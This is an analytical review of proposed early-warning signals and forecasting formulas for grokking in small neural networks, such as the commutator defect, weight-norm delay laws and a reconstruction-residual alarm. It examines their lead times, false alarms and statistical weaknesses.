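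## Does the order of gradient steps start to matter before grokking?

Xu tracked how the loss landscape around a network changes during the wait before grokking. Where the landscape curves, one gradient step changes the gradient for the next, so two steps on different mini-batches can lead from the same starting weights to different final weights depending on their order. Xu measures this difference with the commutator defect and uses a sharp rise in it as an early warning of grokking.

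At moderate learning rates, the alarm fired before grokking began in nearly every run that grokked. It is much less clear how often the alarm also fires in runs that never grok.

### The same two steps in either order

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, starts from the current weights θ and draws two mini-batches, A and B. A plain gradient step on A followed by one on B leads to θ_AB, and the opposite order leads to θ_BA. The commutator defect is

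D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at θ. The step size η belongs to the measurement, not to the training run, and Xu fixes it at 0.001.

The probe works on copies of the weights, so it doesn't alter training. Each pair of batches needs four gradient calculations, and Xu takes the median over several pairs (nine on modular arithmetic, five in a later study). Measuring five pairs every 100 to 500 steps adds roughly 4% to 20% to the gradient calculations of an ordinary run.

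A network with only two weights, x and y, shows how the calculation goes. Let the loss on batch A be ½x² and the loss on batch B be ¼(x + y)². Their Hessians are

H_A = diag(1, 0) and H_B = ½[[1, 1], [1, 1]].

Each loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0 at right angles to it, and the two curved directions are 45° apart. Starting at θ = (1, 1) with η = 0.1:

| | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
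| First gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Weights after one step | (0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Second gradient | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.9, 0) |
| Weights after two steps | (0.805, 0.905) | (0.81, 0.9) |

The endpoints differ by (−0.005, 0.005), a distance of 0.00707. The two first steps have lengths of 0.1 and 0.1414, whose product is 0.01414, so D = 0.00707 / 0.01414 = 0.5.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, derives the general formula for the gap:

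θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms of order η³.

For quadratic losses the extra terms vanish, so D would be 0.5 at any step size. Sweeney uses the formula to choose which of two data sets to fine-tune a language model on first. For instruction data, it picked the better order in 98% of cases with one step on each set and in 73% with 20 steps. The formula therefore predicts effects of order, but less reliably as training moves away from the point of measurement.

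### What a large defect means

Xu presents the defect as a cheap probe of curvature. The two-weight example shows that the connection is loose.

If the loss on batch B were ½y² instead, each batch would move only one weight, so the order would make no difference and D would be 0, even if both curvatures were 1,000. D is also 0 for any two quadratic losses that share a minimum and whose Hessians commute (H_A H_B = H_B H_A). If the minima differ, the order can matter even when the Hessians commute.

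Scaling up the curvature doesn't change the defect either. If both original losses are multiplied by 1,000, the gradients and Hessians also grow by a factor of 1,000, so the numerator and denominator both grow a millionfold and D stays at 0.5. The defect measures how much the curvature differs between two batches, relative to the size of their gradients.

Dividing by the gradients can also make the defect grow near a minimum. In the original example, both losses are lowest at (0, 0) and the Hessians are the same everywhere. The defect is 5 at (0.1, 0.1) and 50 at (0.01, 0.01), because moving ten times closer shrinks the gap between the endpoints tenfold but the product of the gradients a hundredfold. A network that was only settling into its memorised solution could therefore show a rising defect.

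Something like this may happen in practice. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a transformer learned to add the marked numbers in a sequence. Its loss converged by about step 5,000 and its accuracy settled at 100%, but the defect kept rising, with spikes of 100 to 175.

The quadratic example doesn't settle the matter, because the usual classification loss has no minimum at finite weights, and its curvature shrinks along with its gradient. If the two losses are e^(−x) and e^(−(x+y)/√2), which mimic this behaviour, small steps give a defect of about 0.54 however low the loss. Shrinking gradients therefore need not inflate the defect. Plotting the gradient norms next to the defect would help show how much of any rise comes from dividing by them.

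The defect is also computed with plain gradient steps, whereas Xu's grokking runs use AdamW. According to *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), an optimiser's record of past gradients makes the effect of order proportional to η instead of η², which is larger when η is small. Batch order can therefore affect an AdamW run even while the commutator defect is low.

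### The alarm on modular arithmetic

The alarm fires the first time the measured defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, the median of the run's first three measurements. The floor of 20 prevents a false alarm when the baseline is so close to zero that noise alone could multiply it by ten. In the two-weight example, with a baseline of 0.5, the alarm would fire once the weights had moved closer to the minimum than (0.025, 0.025), even though the landscape had not changed.

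Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, using half of each operation's table, three seeds per operation and a weight decay of 1. The models grokked a + b, a − b, a × b and a² + b², but not a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. The mean onset step, with onset defined as 90% test accuracy, ranged from about 1,900 to 3,400 depending on the operation.

The alarm came before onset in all 12 grokking runs, with a lead of 600 to 1,600 steps and an average of 1,117. In one subtraction run, it fired at step 2,000 and onset came at step 3,600, so the lead was 44% of the steps to onset.

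Xu calculates that if the alarm and the onset of grokking were equally likely to come first, the alarm would come first in all 12 runs with a probability of about 0.0002. This is weak support for the alarm, because memorisation would also come before onset in every run. Xu treats these networks as having memorised by step 500, which is about 2,200 steps before onset on average, twice the lead of the defect.

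Xu then tried a much slower setting, with three layers, a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.1. The networks took around 570,000 steps to grok, and the alarm came before grokking in both runs. The length of its lead is uncertain because the paper reports both an average of about 558,000 steps and a lead fraction of 0.55, which do not match. In the paper's example run, the alarm fired near step 185,000 and onset came near step 585,000.

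The perfect record did not hold in a larger sweep of 108 runs, which covered the six operations at six learning rates. The same four operations grokked at every rate, giving up to 72 grokking runs. Xu fitted a curve to the lead times, which grow as grokking slows, but only 43 runs had a detectable alarm and could be included. If all 72 runs grokked, the true-positive rate was about 60%.

The misses probably come mostly from high learning rates. The largest defects at those rates were only about 20 to 60, so some runs may never have exceeded the floor. At rates of 0.003 and above, networks also grokked within 1,000 steps, and Xu notes that the alarm coincided with grokking instead of preceding it.

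### Commands, brackets and several tasks at once

Xu applied the same rule to two tasks outside arithmetic. In SCAN, a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained a transformer with about 1.5 million weights on 2,048 command-action pairs. In the Dyck task, a smaller transformer reads 24 brackets and must give the number still open at each position. Xu trained it on only 50 sequences and tested it on 5,000 others. Both sets of runs used a weight decay of 1 and a range of learning rates.

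On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and in 11 of those the alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking began. The twelfth grokked at step 2,500 without triggering the alarm. Another run with the same learning rate but a different seed triggered it at step 800 and grokked at step 1,700, so whether the alarm triggers can depend on the seed alone.

On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked. The paper's table of individual runs lists an alarm before onset in all 15, but its text gives 14. The alarms came 200 to 65,000 steps before onset, though each lead depends partly on how strictly the experimenter defines onset.

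Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained single networks on addition and multiplication together, or on those two plus a² + b². The alarm came before onset in all 42 conditions, but this total overstates the evidence because the conditions come from only 24 networks. Nine networks account for 27 of the conditions, one for each of their three tasks. The three results from each of these networks are not independent, because they share one set of weights and one defect.

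The two-task results also show that the alarm sometimes gives little warning. At a weight decay of 0.5, it fired at step 15,400 on average and grokking followed at step 16,200, a lead fraction of 4.9%. At weight decays of 1 and 0.1, the lead fractions were 53% and 70%.

Some of the longest lead times may be misleading. At weight decays of 0.3 and below, the defect jumped to between 100 and 5,000 times its baseline and then fell back, sometimes repeatedly, while its rolling median stayed flat until just before grokking. The alarm fires the first time the defect crosses the threshold, so an isolated spike early in training counts as a warning tens of thousands of steps ahead. A rule that waited for a sustained rise would probably have fired much later. Testing whether the early spikes are related to the later grokking would require checking whether they also appear in runs that never grok.

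### Alarms in runs that never grokked

The defect also rose for the two operations that never grokked. It reached 30 to 47 times its baseline, which met the first condition for an alarm, a tenfold rise. In the runs that grokked, it reached at least 513 times its baseline.

Xu gives these runs' growth as multiples of their baselines, not as absolute values, so whether they also cleared the floor of 20 depends on those baselines. A run that peaked at 47 times its baseline would pass 20 if the baseline was above 0.43, and one that peaked at 30 times would need a baseline above 0.67. Xu concludes that the onset of the rise is necessary but not sufficient for grokking, which suggests that these runs had such an onset.

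If the alarm fired in all six of these runs, its false-positive rate was 100% and its precision was 12 out of 18, or 67%, which is the share of runs that grokked.

Raising the threshold to 100 times the baseline would have separated the two groups perfectly, since 100 lies between 47 and 513. But Xu notes that this separation appears only in hindsight, because the two groups' curves overlap early in training. The figures also measure each run's total growth, so a defect might pass 100 times its baseline only around onset, which would give little or no warning. Measuring the lead time at the higher threshold would show whether it is useful.

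The six runs are imperfect controls. Their test accuracy never exceeded 78%, but chance is only about 1% with 97 possible answers, so some of these networks may have learned part of the structure of their task. If so, the defect may have responded to real progress. Controls that cannot learn the task at all, which Howe recommends, would remove this doubt.

Xu reports that the four operations that normally grok showed a comparable rise in the defect when trained without weight decay, although they did not generalise. However, one of the 12 runs without weight decay did grok, at step 41,700, so these runs cannot all be labelled non-grokking. In the two-task study, none of the runs without weight decay grokked, but their final defects ranged from 0 to 52, so at least one ended above the floor of 20.

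Direct measurements of curvature also did not separate the runs that grokked from those that did not. In the two-task study, Xu estimated the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It averaged about −63 at a weight decay of 1 and −17 at 0.1, and runs grokked at both settings. Without weight decay it was about −50, and no run grokked.

The false-positive rate on SCAN and Dyck is unknown. Xu uses "no false positives" to mean that none of the six controls trained without weight decay, three on each task, grokked. This describes the controls' test accuracy, not whether the alarm went off. Xu also does not report whether the alarm went off in the one SCAN run and the one Dyck run that failed to grok at a weight decay of 1.

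The SCAN and Dyck paper recommends measuring the defect every 100 to 500 steps as a practical monitor, and expecting generalisation once it spikes. In the modular arithmetic study, however, Xu compared the defect with two related measures, one of which tracks whether the weights move along the directions in which the order of steps matters. Even together, the three measures could not predict which operations would grok. Xu concluded that the defect can detect a change in the loss landscape but cannot predict whether grokking will follow.

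### Interfering with the gradients

Xu also tested whether the defect helps to cause grokking. In Xu's account, the weights move mainly along a few directions during training while curvature builds up in the others, until the network escapes to a generalising solution. For each attention matrix in the modular arithmetic runs, a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variation in the weights over training.

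Xu first found these main directions in an ordinary run, then trained the network again while either suppressing the part of the gradient outside them or perturbing the weights to raise the defect.

| Task | Ordinary onset | With suppression | With boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | about 1,900 to 3,400 | Removing 75% of the outside gradient delayed onset by 600 to 800 steps. Removing all of it prevented grokking in 12 of 12 runs. | Repeated kicks made no difference. All 27 runs grokked at about step 3,200. |
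| SCAN | 9,500 to 17,500 | Removing outside gradient delayed onset to about 28,500. A penalty on it prevented grokking within the budget. | Mild noise brought onset to about 8,500. One large kick prevented grokking within the budget. |
| Dyck | about 2,900 | Removing outside gradient delayed onset to about 4,500. A penalty also delayed it. | Mild noise brought onset forward by about 40%. One large kick brought it to about 1,500. |

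The complete failure on modular arithmetic is the most dramatic result, but it is the weakest evidence about curvature. Removing all of the outside gradient leaves a network with 290,000 weights only 16 directions in which to learn, and Xu found that confining it to 16 random directions also prevented grokking. Xu's 16 directions are two from each of the four attention matrices in each of the two layers. The embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer would therefore receive no gradient, while weight decay kept shrinking them. Such a network would be unlikely to generalise.

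The milder treatments are more informative. Partially removing Xu's directions delayed grokking, while partially removing random ones changed its onset by fewer than 50 steps. Xu takes this as evidence that the learned directions are special.

However, the random control hardly changes training. A random set of 16 directions contains about 0.7% of the length of a typical gradient, so removing 75% of everything outside them amounts to dividing the whole gradient by four, and AdamW's rescaling largely cancels such a change. The comparison shows that the balance between the main directions and the rest affects the speed of grokking, but not that the defect does.

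The pattern in the two-task study was odder. In one seed at a weight decay of 1, removing 1% of the outside gradient delayed grokking by 29%, and removing 7% delayed it by 203%. With 10%, 15% or 25% removed, the network did not grok within 50,000 steps. With 50% removed, it did grok, at about step 36,900.

Xu suggests that a large deletion changes training enough for the network to generalise in another way. Chance may also play a part. Elsewhere in the paper, removing 25% in the same seed only delayed grokking, from about step 13,900 to 23,700. When one network was trained on three tasks, removing 10% or more prevented grokking within 60,000 steps.

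The evidence that boosting speeds up grokking is weak on SCAN. Xu reports a 32% speed-up over the fastest ordinary seed, but the boosted run grokked at step 8,500, only 11% earlier than that seed's 9,500. In the main SCAN experiment, three ordinary runs at the same learning rate grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200, earlier than the boosted run.

The effect on Dyck is larger. The three ordinary seeds at that learning rate grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, and the boosted run grokked earlier than all of them, at step 1,500. The run with part of its gradient removed grokked at step 4,500, within the range of the ordinary seeds, although Xu started each treated run from the same initial weights as its baseline.

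The five conditions on SCAN and Dyck did not include a kick of the same size in a random direction, so the speed-up on Dyck could come from any disturbance that dislodges the memorised solution, whether or not it raises the defect. Xu did test random kicks on modular arithmetic, where neither they nor kicks along the commutator direction had any effect, even at 500 times the length of a normal gradient step.

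### What "necessary" means

Xu concludes that suppression establishes the necessity of the curvature dynamics on all three tasks. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they changed the gradient directly and the defect only indirectly. They show that a network groks more slowly, or not within its training budget, when it cannot fully follow its gradient outside a few directions. The restricted directions carry much of ordinary learning as well as whatever produces the defect. Testing the defect itself would require keeping it low while leaving the network otherwise free to learn, and none of these interventions did that.

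On Dyck, the network still grokked under both forms of suppression, only more slowly. This implies that the suppressed factor contributes to grokking but isn't necessary for it, unless enough of it remained for grokking to proceed.

Xu also uses "necessary" to mean that the defect rises before every case of grokking. The SCAN run that grokked without an alarm is an exception, as are up to 29 runs in the learning-rate sweep. The defect may have risen too little in those runs to cross the thresholds, but a user of the alarm would still have had no warning.

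Even if the rule held without exception, it would support a conclusion only while the alarm was silent, namely that grokking had not yet begun. That would not justify stopping the run. In the two-task networks with a weight decay of 0.5, the alarm was silent for the first 15,400 steps on average, and an experimenter who stopped training at step 15,000 would have done so about 1,200 steps before the networks generalised.

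## Can a signal say when grokking will happen?

After an early-warning signal appears, a user still has to decide how much longer to train. Xu gives a formula for the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters. The formula relates how far in advance the signal appears to when grokking begins. Other researchers have formulas that need only the run's settings, and these are the baseline for signal-based predictions.

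### Onset from the share of training data

The power law that Notsawo and colleagues used as a stopping rule gives the onset step as

t = a·r^(−γ) + b,

where r is the training share in percent. The constants differ widely between their two tasks:

| Task | γ | a | b | Onset at r = 20 | Onset at r = 30 | Onset at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 7.73 | 1.09 × 10¹⁵ | 1,443 | 97,000 | 5,600 | 1,500 |
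| Multiplication in S5 | 1.18 | 1.85 × 10⁶ | 0 | 54,000 | 33,000 | 18,000 |

Halving the share multiplies the part of the wait that depends on r by 212 for addition, but only by 2.3 for S5.

The exponent does not carry over between experiments, even on the same task. On the S5 curve, cutting the share of the table used for training from 28% to 27% lengthens the wait for generalisation by about 4%. Power and colleagues, who trained transformers of about the same size on the same table, found an increase of 40–50%, which implies an exponent of about 10. Kataria's perceptrons gave an exponent of about 2. The example run of Notsawo and colleagues, trained on half of the addition table, generalised near step 7,000, whereas their curve gives 1,500, presumably because the settings differed.

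The formula also predicts a finite onset for every training share, so it can never predict that a run will fail to grok. Notsawo and colleagues use it only above a minimum share and note that it breaks down as r approaches zero. If grokking has a sharp threshold in the training share, as Bi and colleagues found, the formula would still predict an onset below that threshold.

### Why the wait should depend on learning rate and weight decay

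*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the delay before grokking with a model small enough to solve by hand. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example, but only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly. Musat started the weights at (−1, 1), and within about ten steps they fit the example at roughly (0, 2). Weight decay then took a few hundred steps to move them toward (1, 1), along the line of weights that fit the example.

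The training example pushes both weights equally, so it never changes the gap between them. Only weight decay does. With a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights, the gap after n steps at learning rate η is about 2·exp(−2ηλn). For test inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the mean squared error is then about 2·exp(−4ηλn), and it falls to a level ε after

n = log(2/ε) / (4ηλ)

steps. Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the wait.

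Musat proves that something similar holds for smooth networks trained on squared error, in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay. After memorising, such a network moves in whichever direction shrinks its weights fastest while keeping the training loss at zero. In small networks learning modular addition, the weight updates matched this direction best during grokking.

Several theories predict that the delay before grokking is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a delay of (1 − β)/(ηλ) for linear models trained with momentum β, and finds that the delay in modular addition follows it. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), weight decay sets the speed at which the network learns new features, which also makes the delay inversely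 proportional to weight decay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that models with fixed features have the same scaling as models that learn them, so observing it does not identify the mechanism. Forecasting the delay does not require knowing the mechanism, but it does require the constant of proportionality and the range of settings over which the scaling holds.

### How well the scaling holds

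Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the scaling on small transformers in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. For addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1, they trained five seeds at each of five learning rates and fitted a straight line to onset against 1/η.

| Learning rate | Mean onset | Onset if proportional to 1/η, starting from the run at 0.001 | Onset on the fitted line |
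|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 880 | −5,400 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1,760 | −70 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 3,520 | 10,600 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 8,800 | 42,400 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 17,600 | 95,500 |

The paper reports that the line explains 92% of the variation and takes this as confirmation of inverse proportionality. But at the two highest learning rates, the line predicts that grokking begins before training does, and cutting the learning rate tenfold from 0.001 lengthened the wait 57-fold, not tenfold. The high R² comes mostly from the two settings that took longest to grok, which dominate a fit on the raw scale.

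The effect of weight decay departs from the rule in the other direction. Reducing weight decay from 1 to 0.1 delayed onset from step 2,100 to step 12,700 on average, a sixfold increase where the rule predicts tenfold. In Kataria's perceptrons, the delay also grew more slowly than the rule predicts, for both weight decay and the learning rate.

At a weight decay of 2, the rule predicts onset near step 1,000, but only three of ten seeds grokked, after about 44,000 steps on average. No seed grokked at a weight decay of 5. None grokked at 0.01 or below, but those runs lasted 15,000 steps and the rule predicts onset after step 100,000, so they aren't evidence against the rule.

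### Adding one measurement at memorisation

Truong and colleagues get closer by measuring the size of the weights. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. If weight decay alone acted on the network, V would shrink by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. The time it takes to fall from V_mem, its value when the network has memorised, to V_post, its value after grokking, is therefore proportional to

(1/(ηλ)) · log(V_mem / V_post).

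Across 49 runs with seven moduli, the delay this formula gives had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured delay. The formula uses V_post and a shrinkage rate fitted to each run, so it explains a delay after the event. For forecasting, the paper describes a method that estimates the delay at the moment of memorisation. Its mean error over 60 seeds was 34.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30.0–39.4%.

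The same team went further in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. They replaced V_post with a fixed threshold V_c, which they assume V must reach before the network generalises:

delay ≈ log(V_mem / V_c) / (2κηλ).

The factor κ, about 0.25, corrects for AdamW, whose gradient steps partly offset the shrinking. The team set κ and V_c (2,501) from a single combination of settings, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. V_mem was about 11,900 in that case, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

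They then applied the formula, with both constants fixed, to other runs. On 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, whose delays spanned a factor of 41, the mean error was 17.7%. This is about as good as such a formula can do, since runs with identical settings but different seeds differed by around 20%. Adding perceptrons barely changed the mean error, which was 18.0% over 34 runs. Adding other moduli raised it to 23.3% over 46 runs, and the error for the smallest modulus, 53, was 67%.

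This is the most accurate forecast of onset among the formulas here, but the signal may contribute little to it. The team also found that the ratio of V_c to V_mem is fairly stable within one type of network. If the ratio were constant, the logarithm would be too, and the delay would depend only on the learning rate and weight decay. The 17.7% error should therefore be compared with the error of constant/(ηλ), calibrated on the same runs, because only the difference between the two errors would be due to measuring the weights.

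The constants also need recalibrating for each kind of network. The team measured κ between 0.18 and 0.37 in four architectures. Weights in the transformers from the earlier paper by Truong and colleagues shrank nearly three times as fast as those in the later paper, despite the same learning rate, weight decay and modulus. Someone with a new architecture would have to wait for the network to grok in at least one setting before forecasting the rest.

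*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) gives a reason to expect such formulas to be fragile. When the total size of the weights was held at a fixed multiple ρ of the size at which the network normally groks, the network still grokked at every size tested, but the wait grew as exp(αρ). With the paper's α of about 15 for an attention model, holding the weights 10% larger makes the wait about 4.5 times as long. For a perceptron, α is about half as large, so the wait roughly doubles.

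*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* also casts doubt on some runs labelled as non-grokking. When the size of the weights was frozen at memorisation, none of the three runs grokked. The frozen weights were about 2.2 times their usual size at the onset of grokking. If the perceptron's exponent applied to them, the wait for grokking would be thousands of times longer than normal, and no realistic training run would be long enough to distinguish a delayed run from one that never groks.

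### The lead-time law

Xu fitted a relation of a different kind, between the lead time of the commutator-defect alarm and the onset step:

lead time = C × onset^α.

The exponent α was 1.27 for modular arithmetic (43 runs) and, for the two language-like tasks, 1.18 for SCAN (11 runs) and 1.13 for Dyck (14 runs). The fits look excellent, with R² values of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.91 respectively. Because every exponent is above 1, Xu concludes that the lead time between a spike and grokking grows faster than the total time to grokking, and proposes using the law to predict how long after a spike grokking will happen.

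The strong fit between lead time and onset has little to do with the alarm. Lead time is onset minus the alarm step, so onset appears on both sides of the fit. When the alarm fires early compared with onset, lead time nearly equals onset, so the points fall close to a straight line.

An alarm that always went off at step 1,000, whatever the network was doing, would follow nearly the same law as the defect. Fitting its lead times in the same way, over the same 11 SCAN runs, gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985, compared with 1.18 and 0.990 for the defect. The exponent is above 1 because, for any alarm fixed at step A, the slope of the logarithm of lead time against the logarithm of onset is onset/(onset − A), which is always greater than 1.

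The law also gives impossible lead times for some runs. With Xu's constants for SCAN, lead time is 0.149 × onset^1.18. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, this gives about 139,600 steps, which would put the alarm about 24,600 steps before training began. The real lead time was 112,000 steps. The predicted lead time exceeds the onset step for any SCAN run with an onset beyond about step 39,000. On Dyck, the law gives a lead time of 70,600 steps for a run that grokked at step 68,000.

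Using the law to forecast is harder still. At the moment the alarm fires, the user knows the alarm step s but neither the lead time nor the onset T, and has to solve

T − s = 0.149 × T^1.18.

For an alarm at step 1,000, this equation has two solutions, near steps 2,600 and 33,000. The three SCAN runs whose alarm fired at step 1,000 grokked at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. The equation has no solution for alarms after about step 2,400, so it gives no prediction for the slowest run, whose alarm came at step 3,000.

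### Does the alarm step carry any information about onset?

The fair test compares onset with the alarm step itself. Xu lists both, along with the learning rate, for every run on SCAN and Dyck. The table gives the share of the variation in log onset that the alarm step and the learning rate each explain, using straight-line fits on logarithmic scales.

| Predictor | SCAN, 11 runs | Dyck, 15 runs |
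|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 71% | 63% |
| Alarm step | 56% | 46% |
| Both | 82% | 67% |

The alarm step helps predict when grokking will begin, but less than the learning rate does. Much of the information in the two is the same, because the alarm and grokking both come later in slow runs. Adding the alarm step to the learning rate improves the prediction so little that the gain could be chance in samples of this size.

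Even among runs that differed only in seed, the time of the alarm did not reliably indicate when grokking would happen. On SCAN at a learning rate of 0.0005, the alarm fired at step 1,500 in two runs, which grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000. On Dyck at a learning rate of 0.001, it fired at step 200 in all three seeds, but grokking began anywhere from step 2,900 to step 7,500. On Dyck at 0.0001, the seed with the earliest alarm, at step 1,000, grokked last, at step 44,000, while the seed with the latest alarm, at step 13,500, grokked first, at step 29,000.

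### The same alarm with a different onset

Xu's SCAN and Dyck results show how much the definition of onset matters. Onset is usually defined there as 98% test accuracy at three consecutive evaluations, but one analysis used the first step at which test accuracy reached 95%. Six runs appear under both definitions, and each run's alarm comes at the same step under both. The Dyck runs use a learning rate of 0.001 and the SCAN runs use 0.0001.

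| Run | Alarm | Onset at 95% | Lead | Onset at 98%, three times | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, seed 42 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, seed 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, seed 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 7,500 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, seed 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 6,500 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 7,200 | 6,200 |

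The stricter definition makes the lead 2.3 to 9 times as long, although the alarm is no better. It also changes the order in which the networks grok. Of the three SCAN seeds, seed 2024 is the fastest to grok at 95% and the slowest at 98%, so a signal that ranked the runs perfectly under one definition would rank them wrongly under the other.

The gap between first reaching 98% test accuracy and staying there for three evaluations is widest when accuracy oscillates. On Dyck at a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy crossed the 98% line 80 to 87 times in each run. With seed 42, it first reached 98% at step 900, when the alarm fired, but did not stay there for three evaluations until step 11,900. The alarm's lead is therefore 11,000 steps in Xu's list, but zero if counted from the first crossing.

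The definitions of onset also differ between the tasks used to measure the three exponents. For modular arithmetic, Xu dates onset from the first step at 90%. Comparing 1.27 with 1.18 and 1.13 therefore mixes any difference between the tasks with a difference in how onset is measured.

### What a usable forecast would contain

A forecast that someone could act on would include a definition of onset, a predicted onset step, an interval around that step, and the probability that the run will not grok within its training budget. The forecaster would issue it at a known step, using only what was measurable by then.

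The formula in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* comes closest to this. If its errors were roughly normal, a mean error of 17.7% would correspond to an 80% interval of about 28% on either side of the forecast. The forecast in the example above would then be 3,100 steps after memorisation, probably between 2,200 and 4,000. The formula cannot give the probability that a network never groks, because it predicts a grokking time for any network whose weights start above the threshold. The percentage error does not reflect this weakness, because it cannot be calculated for runs that never grok.

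Scoring should therefore include runs that ended before the network generalised. If a forecast puts the onset between steps 2,200 and 4,000 and the network has still not generalised at step 20,000, the forecast was wrong, even though the true onset is unknown. An 80% interval should contain the onset in about 80% of runs, and among forecasts that meet this standard, those with narrower intervals are better.

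The forecaster should be tested on runs with new seeds and with settings that were not used for calibration. A forecast from the settings alone, such as Kataria's, should be tested on the same runs.

Forecast errors are better measured as factors than as percentages. A forecast that is too early can be off by at most 100% of the true delay, but one that is too late can be off by any amount, so average percentage error favours formulas that guess early. Early guesses are the more harmful ones when deciding when to stop a run, because they can end it before it groks. Stopping at the central estimate would end about half of the runs that were going to grok, so the stopping point has to come from the upper end of the forecast interval.

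## Do a model's outputs become harder to track before grokking, and at what cost in false alarms?

Measuring the commutator defect requires extra gradient calculations each time. Wang and colleagues look for a warning sign that takes less computation, using the network's outputs on 100 fixed training examples. They fit a linear model to how these outputs change over a short stretch of training, and find that the linear model's error, called the reconstruction residual, rises around the time of grokking.

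An earlier paper, *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (2023), used related mathematics to compare training runs and found that transformers that grok follow different dynamics from those that do not. Its comparison uses complete runs, so it cannot warn of grokking before it happens. Wang and colleagues instead fit a new linear model to each stretch of a single run.

### From answers to a residual

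The networks were two-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97 from 40% of the table, with a budget of 6,000 steps. The calculation has five steps:

1. Every second training step, record the log-probability that the network gives to the right answer on each of the 100 examples. The value is 0 when the network is certain and about −4.6 when it spreads its guess evenly over 97 answers.
2. Reduce the 100 values to 19 quantiles, from the 5% level to the 95% level. These show how the values are spread but not which example has which value.
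3. Stack several successive sets of quantiles into one longer list, ξₜ.
4. Cut training into windows of 500 steps. In each window, find the matrix A that comes closest to turning every list into the next one.
5. Keep the ten leading patterns (eigenvectors) of A, each of which grows, shrinks or oscillates at a fixed rate. Start them from the first list in the window, let them run to the end, and compare the result ξ̂ₜ with the recorded lists.

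The residual is the size of the total error relative to the size of the signal:

Res = √(Σ‖ξₜ − ξ̂ₜ‖²) / √(Σ‖ξₜ‖²).

A change of direction inside a window raises the residual, as an example with a single number and no stacking shows. If the recorded values are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, halving each time reproduces them exactly and the residual is 0. If they are 8, 4, 2, 4 and 8, the best single multiplier is 0.8. Starting from 8, it gives 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and 3.3, and the residual is 0.48.

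Stacking lets the linear model use earlier values as well as the current one. Multiplying the current value by a constant cannot predict a wave, because the wave passes through the same value while rising and while falling. But a wave of frequency ω exactly satisfies xₜ₊₁ = 2cos(ω)·xₜ − xₜ₋₁, which is linear in the current and previous values. Stacking combined with linear fitting is called Hankel dynamic mode decomposition. According to *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023), it works particularly well for ergodic systems with simple long-run behaviour. Ergodic systems keep returning to the same states, whereas a network that has grokked does not normally go back to memorising, so the fit can only be a local approximation.

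The signal needs no test data and very little computation. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, evaluating 100 examples every second step adds about 3% to training with mini-batches of 512. The paper gives the number of stacked sets as 4 in one place and 32 in another, so anyone repeating the experiment would first have to settle which value to use. With 32, each list has 608 entries and a window has only 218 pairs of lists. An unrestricted matrix could normally fit these pairs exactly, so the residual would come from keeping only ten patterns.

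### Ten alarms on seventeen runs

The alarm fires when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues chose both numbers as rules of thumb and tested the rule on runs with four new seeds. Five of these runs grokked, and twelve had not grokked by step 6,000. They also report results for two simpler rules that need only one window above the threshold.

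| Alarm rule | Caught before onset | False alarms | Precision | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 (TPR 1.00) | 11 of 12 (FPR 0.92) | 31% | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 (TPR 0.80) | 6 of 12 (FPR 0.50) | 40% | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 (TPR 0.40) | 3 of 12 (FPR 0.25) | 40% | not reported |
| Alarm on every run | 5 of 5 | 12 of 12 | 29% | – |

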